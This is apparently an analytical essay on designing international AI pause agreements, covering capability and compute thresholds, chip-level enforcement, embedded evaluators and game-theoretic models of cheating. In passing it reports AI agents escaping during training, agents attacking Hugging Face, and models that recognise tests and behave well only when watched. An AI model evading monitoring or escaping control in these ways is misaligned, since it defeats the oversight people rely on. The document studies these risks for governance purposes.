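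Kaplan's alternative is to track loss alongside a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also thinks AI's share of the work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual scores. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they give a lab more room to choose how it counts than perplexity on a shared text, which is cruder but easier for an outsider to check.

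An agreement could use several measures and require a slowdown when any one of them crosses its limit. A lab would then gain little by distorting a single score or by moving its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. However, each added measure also makes an unnecessary slowdown more likely.

### False alarms and late warnings

Suppose five labs test 20 models a year between them, and one of those models is dangerous. The test catches a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and wrongly fails a safe one 5 percent of the time. With 19 safe models, there is a 62 percent chance of at least one false alarm during the year, and under coordinated pausing each false alarm could stop all five labs.

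A model can cause a false alarm if it has memorised the answers to a test without having the underlying skill, as Karnofsky warns. A second test with fresh questions would help. If labs had to stop only after a model failed two independent tests, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 5 percent, but the chance of catching a dangerous model would also fall, from 90 to 81 percent. Under a reasonable compromise, the first failure would start a short automatic hold while the auditor repeats the test, and a second failure would start the full pause.

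A missed danger is worse, and it may become more common. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, and today's main methods of auditing them to become less effective. A model that behaves well only when tested would pass. The 90 percent in the example might then fall without anyone noticing.

Even an accurate test can come too late. If labs test every three months and need six months to build safeguards, a test has to give warning nine months before a model can do serious harm. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, with the duty beginning when tests suggest a model is fairly near the tripwire. Waiting until training has finished is also risky, because the agent that led OpenAI to pause in September escaped during training.

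The right size for the buffer depends on the speed of progress, which can change abruptly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line to OpenAI's figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A buffer of 0.022 would have given a year's warning at the old rate but gives only about seven weeks at the new one. The acceleration may be partly an artefact of the measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects, but drafters should still set the buffer in months of expected progress and recalculate it often.

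### Thresholds that move when a model reaches them

A company has the strongest reason to rewrite a threshold when its model is about to cross it. By then it will have spent heavily on the model, and its staff will have grown used to capabilities that would once have alarmed them. Some changes will be justified, because tests improve and researchers learn that a feared skill does less harm than they expected. Altman and Brockman's limits are even supposed to loosen over time. But when a company changes its threshold, a rival can't easily tell whether the change is an honest correction or an excuse.

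A company whose model fails a test may claim that the threshold was too strict. The agreement can make this excuse less useful by delaying any loosening: "A developer may tighten its threshold at any time. A looser threshold applies only to training runs that begin at least 12 months after the auditor has approved it." A company could then correct a bad threshold, but the model that had just failed would still be held to the old one. The auditor should approve a looser threshold only on evidence about the danger, and never because a competitor has gone ahead.

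This protects only thresholds that somebody wrote down in time. Supporters of retroactive if-then commitments argue that developers should now do what careful people would have promised several years ago, before such commitments existed, if someone had described today's models to them. Alaga and Schuett's 2023 list of potentially dangerous capabilities included discovering security flaws in software, planning over long periods and being aware of being an AI. Stanciuc's account of OpenAI's progress since then includes expert-level cybersecurity. If the labs had set a threshold in 2023 for finding serious security flaws, they would probably have crossed it by now.

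The argument has some force because people who judged the danger earlier had less money at stake and had not gradually grown used to it. Its weakness is that nobody made the promise, so anyone can imagine one strict enough to require a pause today or lax enough to require nothing. Some skills that would have sounded alarming in 2020 have also turned out to be manageable, and developers who would reject an immediate pause are unlikely to accept a trigger that has already been met. A more practical use of the idea is to shift the burden of proof. If a lab's models now have a capability that its own earlier documents, or a list like the one from 2023, described as dangerous, the lab should have to show the auditor what it has since learned that makes continuing safe.

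## Compute as the trigger

In the sample pledge given earlier, each lab promised not to start a training run larger than the largest it had completed. That pledge doesn't require testing for dangerous skills, because it limits compute. Treaty drafters favor compute limits for the same reason. A developer can calculate how much compute a model will need before training it, so a duty to stop can begin before the dangerous model exists. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

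The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, training takes about six operations (FLOP) per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is six times a cap of 10²⁴.

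A run of that size is hard to hide. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about 18 days to complete it, while 16 would take 30 years. The 10,000 chips cost roughly $300 million at 2025 prices and need a large building with a lot of electricity.

### What to count and where to set the cap

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would stop training runs above an agreed size. The two main thresholds they consider are the total FLOP in a training run, with 10²⁵ as a commonly suggested starting point, and the speed of a group of chips, for which they mention 10²⁰ operations per second. They think memory speed and the speed of the connections between chips are too complicated and variable to serve as the main trigger.

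The two main thresholds, one on a cluster's speed and one on the total compute used in a training run, can give very different results. A cluster that runs at 10²⁰ operations per second has about 100,000 H100s, and at 40 percent of peak speed it would finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in three days. A cluster a tenth of that size would finish the same run in a month without reaching the speed threshold. A speed limit is useful for deciding which buildings to inspect, but the duty to stop should depend on total compute.

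MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, uses totals and sets them much lower.

| Training compute | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code, data and compute estimate in advance, uses only approved techniques, and waits for inspectors on site to agree |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

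The example model would be illegal, as would new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI notes that by 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap below existing practice because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous and better methods will get more capability from each FLOP. They compare it to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The proposed AI treaty's technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

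A cap also needs counting rules. The draft counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as training, and prevents developers from lowering their count by switching to less precise arithmetic. However, its limits apply to each run, so a lab could in principle train the example model up to 10²⁴ FLOP and then add fifty permitted stages of 10²³ FLOP each. Inspectors would presumably refuse to approve this, but the treaty would be safer if it counted all the training that has gone into a model.

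### Finding the chips

Under MIRI's draft, any connected group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must move to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might own that many. An unmonitored group of that size could complete a training run of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, but would need five years to reach 10²⁴. The rule also covers groups with more memory than 16 H100s, to make it harder to spread a banned run across many small groups.

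Governments would have to find the chips that companies already own, using sales records, electricity use and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of tracking only new chips, because the danger depends on how many chips remain unmonitored, even if new production soon makes them a small share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration, since the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

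Al Ramiah and colleagues organise their controls in three layers. The regulatory layer decides who may make, buy and use chips, through export controls and production quotas. The traceability layer tracks chips from factory to owner and identifies customers who rent large amounts of computing power. The technical layer builds limits into the hardware. Each layer needs rules, enforcement and compliance checks, which they compare respectively to a tax code, tax withholding by employers, and an audit. A quota without a register of owners, for instance, would limit how many chips exist but would not reveal that one company had bought most of them.

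### Chips that enforce the limit themselves

If chips could stop a banned run themselves, inspectors would have less to do. The technical layer includes four such devices, but none is both secure and ready for use. The estimates of how much research remains are from 2025 or earlier.

| Device | How it works | Research needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) | A second processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, watches its work and can stop it at a FLOP limit | Several years | Nobody has built it at scale |
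| Offline licence | The chip stops or slows down once it has used its FLOP budget, until the owner obtains a new licence | Within a year | Owners could alter the chip's built-in software or forge a licence |
| Fixed set | Each chip can exchange data quickly with only a small number of others | Less than a year | Developers can spread training across many sets |
| Model locking | The chip encrypts the trained weights, so that only approved chips can run the model | One to five years | The developer can still use the model internally |

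FlexHEGs could enforce a cap most precisely. Each processor would pass its results to the next with a secure receipt recording how much computation had gone into them. The receipts would add up to the total computation used to produce the finished weights, including earlier stages of training. If each chip only counted its own computation, a developer could evade the cap by dividing a large run among many chips.

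Offline licences could arrive much sooner, through an update to existing chips. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can unlock later. But a licence limits how much a chip computes, whatever the purpose. An H100 at 40 percent of peak speed performs about 10²¹ FLOP a month, so a company that used 10,000 of them to answer customers' questions would need licences for about 10²⁵ FLOP a month. It could instead use those licences for a training run ten times larger than MIRI's cap. Licences are therefore better suited to shutting down a data centre than to stopping only its training.

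Fixed sets are becoming less useful. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which large-scale training achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual connection speed.

For now, people would have to do most of the enforcement. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips at first, because an owner could refuse to install an update if nobody could find the chips.

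### How soon the example model fits under the cap

The main weakness of a fixed cap is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the sixfold reduction needed to bring the example model under the cap would take about 21 months (log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 halvings). A developer could then legally train an equally capable model.

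More recent estimates of the rate are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a 10-fold fall each year, with an 80 percent chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares models released from 2023 to 2025 and finds a 16-fold to 60-fold fall each year, depending on how one combines the data. Its overall forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with a range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

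| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for it to halve | Time until the example model fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 12 months | 31 months |
| 2.8 times (the older estimate) | 8 months | 21 months |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 3.6 months | 9 months |
| 20 times (MIRI's forecast) | 2.8 months | 7 months |
| 50 times (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 2.1 months | 5½ months |

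The cap would hold back the example model for about nine months, on the best current estimate. But the compute needed may fall in sudden jumps rather than at the average rate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another invention of that size would bring the example model under the cap at once.

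These rates might not continue during a pause. Epoch AI points out that a tenfold gain each year implies a millionfold gain in efficiency over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models' designs are not that different. Some of the gain probably came from using more compute, because certain improvements help large models much more than small ones. In one set of experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that such improvements exist but suspects they account for little of the progress that companies measure internally, because companies probably measure it every few months. If a cap stopped training runs from growing, gains of this kind would shrink, but nobody has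 measured by how much at the scale of frontier models.

Developers can also reproduce a model's abilities with less compute through distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the original training compute. Models from before the agreement could still serve as teachers, so a cap would do little to stop others from copying existing abilities with little compute. But distillation does not by itself produce a model that surpasses the best available teacher, so a fixed cap should delay new abilities for longer than it delays the spread of existing ones.

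### Why METR's sevenfold figure is not an efficiency rate

OpenAI's pretraining has recently accelerated, which might suggest that even these estimates are too slow. Cotra, Denain and their colleague calculated two rates for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. The rates differ by a factor of about seven, even without OpenAI's newest internal model.

Multiplying the efficiency rates in the table by seven would be a mistake. Loss falls when a developer uses more compute or uses it more efficiently, and OpenAI's curve does not separate the two effects. A cap would have blocked only the progress that came from using more compute.

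In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks much of the acceleration has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and Brockman described the model it finished around March as the result of two years of research arriving at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the research it had accumulated and then used computing power that was already available. The commenter treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it. If correct, it would make the long-term trend somewhat less worrying, but it would not ease concerns about a pause, because labs could accumulate research and chips in the same way during one.

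Other evidence suggests that efficiency gains are accelerating. A METR employee quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks compute efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. If efficiency gains also came twice as fast, a tenfold yearly fall in required compute would become a hundredfold fall, and the example model would fit under the cap in less than five months.

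### Gains after pretraining

The formula of 6 × parameters × tokens covers only pretraining and, like a perplexity limit, misses the gains from reinforcement learning. MIRI's draft does count reinforcement learning as training, so a lab could not avoid the cap just by moving compute there. But even a small amount of reinforcement learning can improve a model substantially. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained about tenfold in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests, more than the sixfold gain the example model needs.

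The gains are uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such tasks. A cap set to account for the fastest gains would be stricter than necessary for some abilities.

Using more compute to run a model can also make it more capable, and a training cap does not limit this. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. With the compute needed to train the example model, a lab could have an existing model of the same size write 30 trillion tokens, perhaps by trying each of a million hard problems many times. The lab could then train another model on the best answers.

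Scher and colleagues therefore want AI development to stop before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. After that point, an agreement would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be much more intrusive. AI is already doing a growing share of AI research in 2026, so an agreement signed now would probably need some limits on use from the start.

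### Lowering the cap

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could use broad capability tests to lower the cap as methods improve. The panel would reduce the cap whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model. But it could respond only to improvements that somebody revealed, so it would also need a generous safety margin.

MIRI's draft allows the head of its technical body to change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. A country with an efficient new method would have good reason to use its veto. A better rule would make reductions automatic: "The cap falls by half every four months. The technical body may lower it sooner if it publishes its evidence. Only a unanimous vote of the parties may delay a reduction."

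That schedule is slightly slower than Epoch AI's best guess. But if the true rate were only twofold a year, the schedule would make the rule about four times stricter every year and ban models that had previously been legal. The parties would have to decide whether they would rather risk a rule that is too strict or one that is too loose.

A fixed cap may be enough for a short pause. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, it improves by a factor of about 3.2 in six months, so the parties could set the cap at less than a third of the level that worries them and leave it there. At the top of Epoch AI's range, they would need to set it at a seventh of that level. No fixed cap would be low enough for MIRI's pause, which could last for decades.

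A falling compute cap eventually becomes very hard to enforce. If training becomes ten times more efficient each year, then after two years 16 unmonitored H100s could train a model as capable as the example in less than four months, instead of 30 years. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall too, and inspections would have to extend from data centres to university labs and eventually to people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

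### Limiting chips and research

Limits on the total number of chips would restrict every use of compute, including reinforcement learning and running finished models. Al Ramiah and colleagues include production quotas among their controls, and MIRI's draft would require chip factories to accept monitoring or close. Quotas would also keep parties from building up computing power during a pause. However, hospitals, businesses and scientists would have to compete for the same limited supply, and quotas would not stop developers from using existing chips more efficiently.

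For that reason MIRI's draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover methods that would greatly increase general capabilities or reduce the compute needed for training, as well as more efficient AI chips and ways of spreading training across distant computers. The technical body would supervise some of this work and ban the rest, while leaving narrow applications such as medical diagnosis alone. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative, because AI would otherwise keep advancing through better methods even if computing power were limited.

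Such a ban would have to cover more than model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient. They warn that data quality may matter less for larger models, and that improvements in design also made it possible to use more compute. Still, their result suggests that a ban on new designs alone would miss an important source of progress. MIRI's draft also covers data selection and generation, but much of that work looks like ordinary data processing.

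This research also takes very little compute. Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft. One H100 can do such a run in about seven hours. Limits on chips would not stop research on that scale, so enforcement would depend on knowing what the researchers were doing. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and propose interviews and protection for whistleblowers. That estimate may be a poor guide once AI systems can do the research themselves.

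## Checking compliance, deterring cheating and ending the agreement

Suppose a developer has joined a pause and is considering training a model in secret. If nobody finds out, it will be 10 better off than if it had kept its promise. If inspectors catch it, it will be 5 worse off. When they catch it with probability *p*, cheating is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 5*p*, or 10 − 15*p*, so the developer has a reason to comply only if *p* exceeds two-thirds. With *G* for the gain from undetected cheating and *L* for the loss after detection, the general rule is:

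required chance of detection = *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If cheating developers stood to lose 20 instead of 5, the chance of punishment needed to deter them would fall to one in three. The loss could come from fines, confiscated chips, sanctions or rivals going back to racing. But the threat deters only a developer that expects the others to act. If inspectors catch 80 percent of violations and the other parties respond in three-quarters of those cases, a cheating developer has a 60 percent chance of losing anything, which is too low to deter it when the loss is 5.

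The chance of detection grows with time. If each monthly inspection has a one in five chance of finding a secret project, the chance that inspectors will have found it is 49 percent after three months and 67 percent after five. Cheating is therefore more tempting if the project would produce results within three months than if it would take six. Combining detection methods also helps. Three methods that each catch 30 percent of cheats would together catch 66 percent if they fail independently, but much less if one trick, such as hiding the chips in an undeclared building, could defeat all three.

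### What each method can reveal

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | Training plans, internal models, compute records | Work on computers the company doesn't disclose | Yes, though companies still control the access |
| Inspection of chips and data centres | How many chips a site has and, with its logs, what they are doing | Undeclared sites; training disguised as other work | Inspectors could count chips today, but no pause agreement lets them in |
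| Electricity and purchase records | Large undeclared sites and large orders | Small clusters; smuggled or home-made chips; what the chips are for | Yes, for large sites |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and the intention behind them | Projects with few staff, or with loyal or frightened ones | Yes, but protection is uneven |

Counting chips is most useful if the parties must declare all of them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, 2026) describes a pause with this rule, taken from the AI Futures Project's scenario Plan A. The United States and China declare their compute, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and all training takes place in audited clusters. An undeclared cluster is then a violation whatever it is used for, so inspectors who find one don't have to prove that it trained a model. In a declared data centre they do need to check the logs, because the same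 chips can run models for customers one day and train a new one the next.

Gan cites an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a cluster is not training a model may also learn how its owner trains models, or where to attack the cluster.

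Electricity records can expose a large site but not a small one. Ten thousand H100 chips draw about 7 megawatts at full power, not counting cooling. The 16 chips that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored draw about 11 kilowatts, as much as a home charger for an electric car. Purchase records show little about chips that a country makes for itself. Chips that enforce a limit on their own would fill some of these gaps, but they are not ready.

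Whistleblowers are most useful against big projects. If each of 200 people on a secret training run has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. As AI does more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people who might object, so whistleblowing will become less effective.

Gan considers it unsettled whether declarations, training records and inspections are technically effective for AI. Nearly all the evidence from practice is about evaluators.

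### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the behaviour behind July's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion, since it tests models for covert misbehaviour and would like to do this work. But the argument applies even more strongly to a pause, because a company could train a forbidden model for months before an outsider had anything to test.

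Amodei promised in September to give evaluators access like an employee's while the work was going on. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees have workspace, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions.

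METR had already been working at Anthropic since August, studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including figures on training compute. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. An evaluator would need the same compute figures to check a cap on training.

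Readers of the results saw much less than the evaluators did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

That arrangement could work for a pause, because knowing whether a company has complied matters more to its rivals than seeing its training data. The agreement should let a company keep its evidence confidential but require the evaluator to publish its findings. It should also count repeated inconclusive findings as a breach, since otherwise a company could cheat and then refuse to cooperate with the evaluator. The terms could read: "Each month the evaluator will publish one of three findings: the developer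 complied, it did not comply, or the evaluator could not tell. The developer may not edit or delay the finding. Two months of 'could not tell' count as a breach."

Rivals would then have to trust the evaluator. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks they could not trust METR because it has too few staff, too many personal ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Drafters could deal with these ties by letting a developer's rivals approve its evaluators. Revocable access is a more serious problem, because a developer could remove the evaluators before cheating. Ending their access should therefore count as a breach and release the other parties immediately.

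The supervisors inside banks, whom Amodei gives as the precedent, don't have this weakness, because American bank examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's records and the bank can't dismiss them. But supervision can still fail if the chance of detection is high and the chance of a response is low. The Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that Fed supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

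OpenAI's version is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access, although Transluce can publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

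Critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

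By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the terms of their agreement. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). A pause agreement could not survive long if its parties had a similar dispute about whether evaluators were allowed access.

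OpenAI may learn a good deal from these pilots about how its models behave, but their terms would be unsuitable for checking a pause. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and those are the models a company would train in breach of a pause. The rule on unapproved staff would also discourage a whistleblower from going to Apollo's team. None of the four has the job of accounting for all of OpenAI's compute, so they could confirm only that the work they were shown complied.

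### How a follower catches up with a paused leader

Cheating has to be detected early enough for the other side to respond. Gan's paper calculates how long detection can take for a leading country and a follower about six months behind, and how that limit changes during a pause.

In the model, the follower advances by doing its own research and by picking up what the leader has already discovered, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

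Suppose the leader is 100 points ahead when it stops. Each month the follower gains 2.5 points from its own research and a tenth of the remaining gap from diffusion. At first it gains 12.5 points a month, and at that speed it would need only eight months. But by the time the gap is 20 points, it gains only 4.5 a month. If *a* is the follower's own research speed, *δ* the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *G*₀ the gap at the start, the catch-up time is:

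*T* = ln(1 + *δG*₀/*a*) / *δ*

In the example this is ln(5)/0.1, or about 16 months, twice the apparent lead. A country that stops alone therefore has more time than its lead suggests, but that time is still limited.

When both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same but their stocks of chips keep growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so the speed at which a country could do research doubles every year. If the follower starts cheating a year into the pause, its own research is twice as fast as it would have been on the first day.

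| When the follower starts to cheat | Own research in the example | Catch-up time in the example | Catch-up time in Gan's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 2.5 points a month | 16 months | 12 months |
| After one year | 5 points a month | 11 months | 8.6 months |
| After two years | 10 points a month | 7 months | 5.7 months |

A rule that inspectors must detect cheating within, say, ten months would be strict enough on the first day but too lax a year later, when the follower could catch up in 8.6 months.

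### When monitoring costs more than the pause is worth

Gan then asks whether both countries would agree to pay for enough monitoring. In the paper's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one country breaks out while its rival keeps waiting, it gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. These payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors find the breakout in time, the rival restarts and both countries race again, so each gets 1.

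A cheat gains 0.7 over compliance if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it in time. The rule at the start of this section therefore requires a 32 percent chance (0.7/2.2) of detection within the response time *w*, which is the catch-up time minus any delay in restarting. If inspectors would find a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of finding it in time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). With 12 months to respond, a rate of 0.032 is enough, or an average of one finding every 31 months. With 5.7 months, the rate must be about twice as high.

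Each country pays 27 for each unit of *m*, and it gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race. It will therefore refuse to pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056. Cooperation is possible only if, for both countries, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout is no more than they are willing to buy:

ln[(breakout − race) / (pause − race)] / *w* ≤ (pause − race) / cost of monitoring

The words stand for the payoffs 3.2, 1 and 2.5. With these numbers, the response time must be at least 6.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but each country would lose more from the monitoring than it gained from the pause.

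Gan reports how this date moves when one input changes.

| Change to the example | Response or catch-up time needed | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.4 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.9 months | 10.9 |

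Matched safety research makes the pause safer, and therefore more valuable, without making a breakout more attractive. In the physical model, this research cuts the risk of catastrophe by 32 percent over a 36-month pause. Gan applies that cut to the 10 percent risk assumed in the game, which lowers the risk to 6.8 percent and raises the payoff from pausing to 2.6.

The 25.5 and 31.8 months are separate results, although the abstract can be read as adding the second change to the first. Cheaper monitoring alone produces the 31.8 months. The game stops applying at that point because the example assumes a 36-month pause, and with 4.2 months left the leader will restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up. Gan gives no result for both changes together, but adding matched research could not move the date later within a 36-month pause, because cheaper monitoring alone already reaches the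 end of the game's range.

### The assumptions behind the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the method, and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on strategic control, so the dates are not forecasts. The shrinking response time is a more robust result, but it depends on compute growing during the pause. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end in month 10.9. If the parties froze their stocks of chips, the response time in the model would stop shrinking, which is a strong argument for the production quotas discussed earlier.

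The follower in the main example is also very weak. It does only as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce, and 81 percent of its initial progress comes from diffusion. By comparison, China had about a fifth as much AI supercomputer performance as the United States in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues. Gan's closest case to that ratio is a follower with 42 percent of the leader's research capacity, or about 18 percent of its compute by the paper's conversion. At the start, that follower would need 7.6 months to catch up, and cooperation lasts only until month 2.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation beyond a year, so cheaper monitoring matters far more against this rival than against the weaker one. If the follower were six months behind with equal compute, an agreement could not begin at the original monitoring cost.

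Three other assumptions favour a longer agreement or a shorter one:

- The leader's breakout is assumed to leave the follower 12 months to respond, however late in the pause it begins. If that time shrinks as compute grows, cooperation can end in month 12.4.
- A breakout counts as a success once the follower passes the frozen leader. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced level of AI first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat.
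- The risks in the game are much milder than those in the simulation, where racing leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time. When a race is that dangerous, the leader would stay paused even after catching a cheat. Its threat therefore deters nobody until several months of safety research have made racing less deadly. Cooperation then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

In this model, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating also would not reliably stop it. A country that broke out anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, which would alarm a government that feared its rival was irrational or badly informed. Cutting the success rate to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country 5.2, when the pause is worth only 1.5.

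Drafters can use the model without believing its dates. They should base the inspection schedule on how quickly a rival could catch up, and make inspections more frequent as that time gets shorter. A clause could read: "Inspectors will visit every declared site at least every three months in the first year and every month after that. The parties will recalculate the catch-up time every six months." The parties should also practise restarting development, because each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months.

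### Dates, milestones and votes

A shrinking response time is one reason to decide in advance how a pause will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none specified how to tell when the treaty had achieved its purpose and could lapse. Their exit provisions mostly cover members that want to leave early.

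Finke considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to limit compute, similar to the limit in MIRI's draft, and separates conditions for relaxing the limit from conditions for ending the agreement. Finke grades each kind of condition on how accurately it tracks the real danger, how easily the parties can verify it, how much freedom it leaves them and whether it has worked before, giving the most weight to accuracy and the least to precedent.

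| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Freedom for states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
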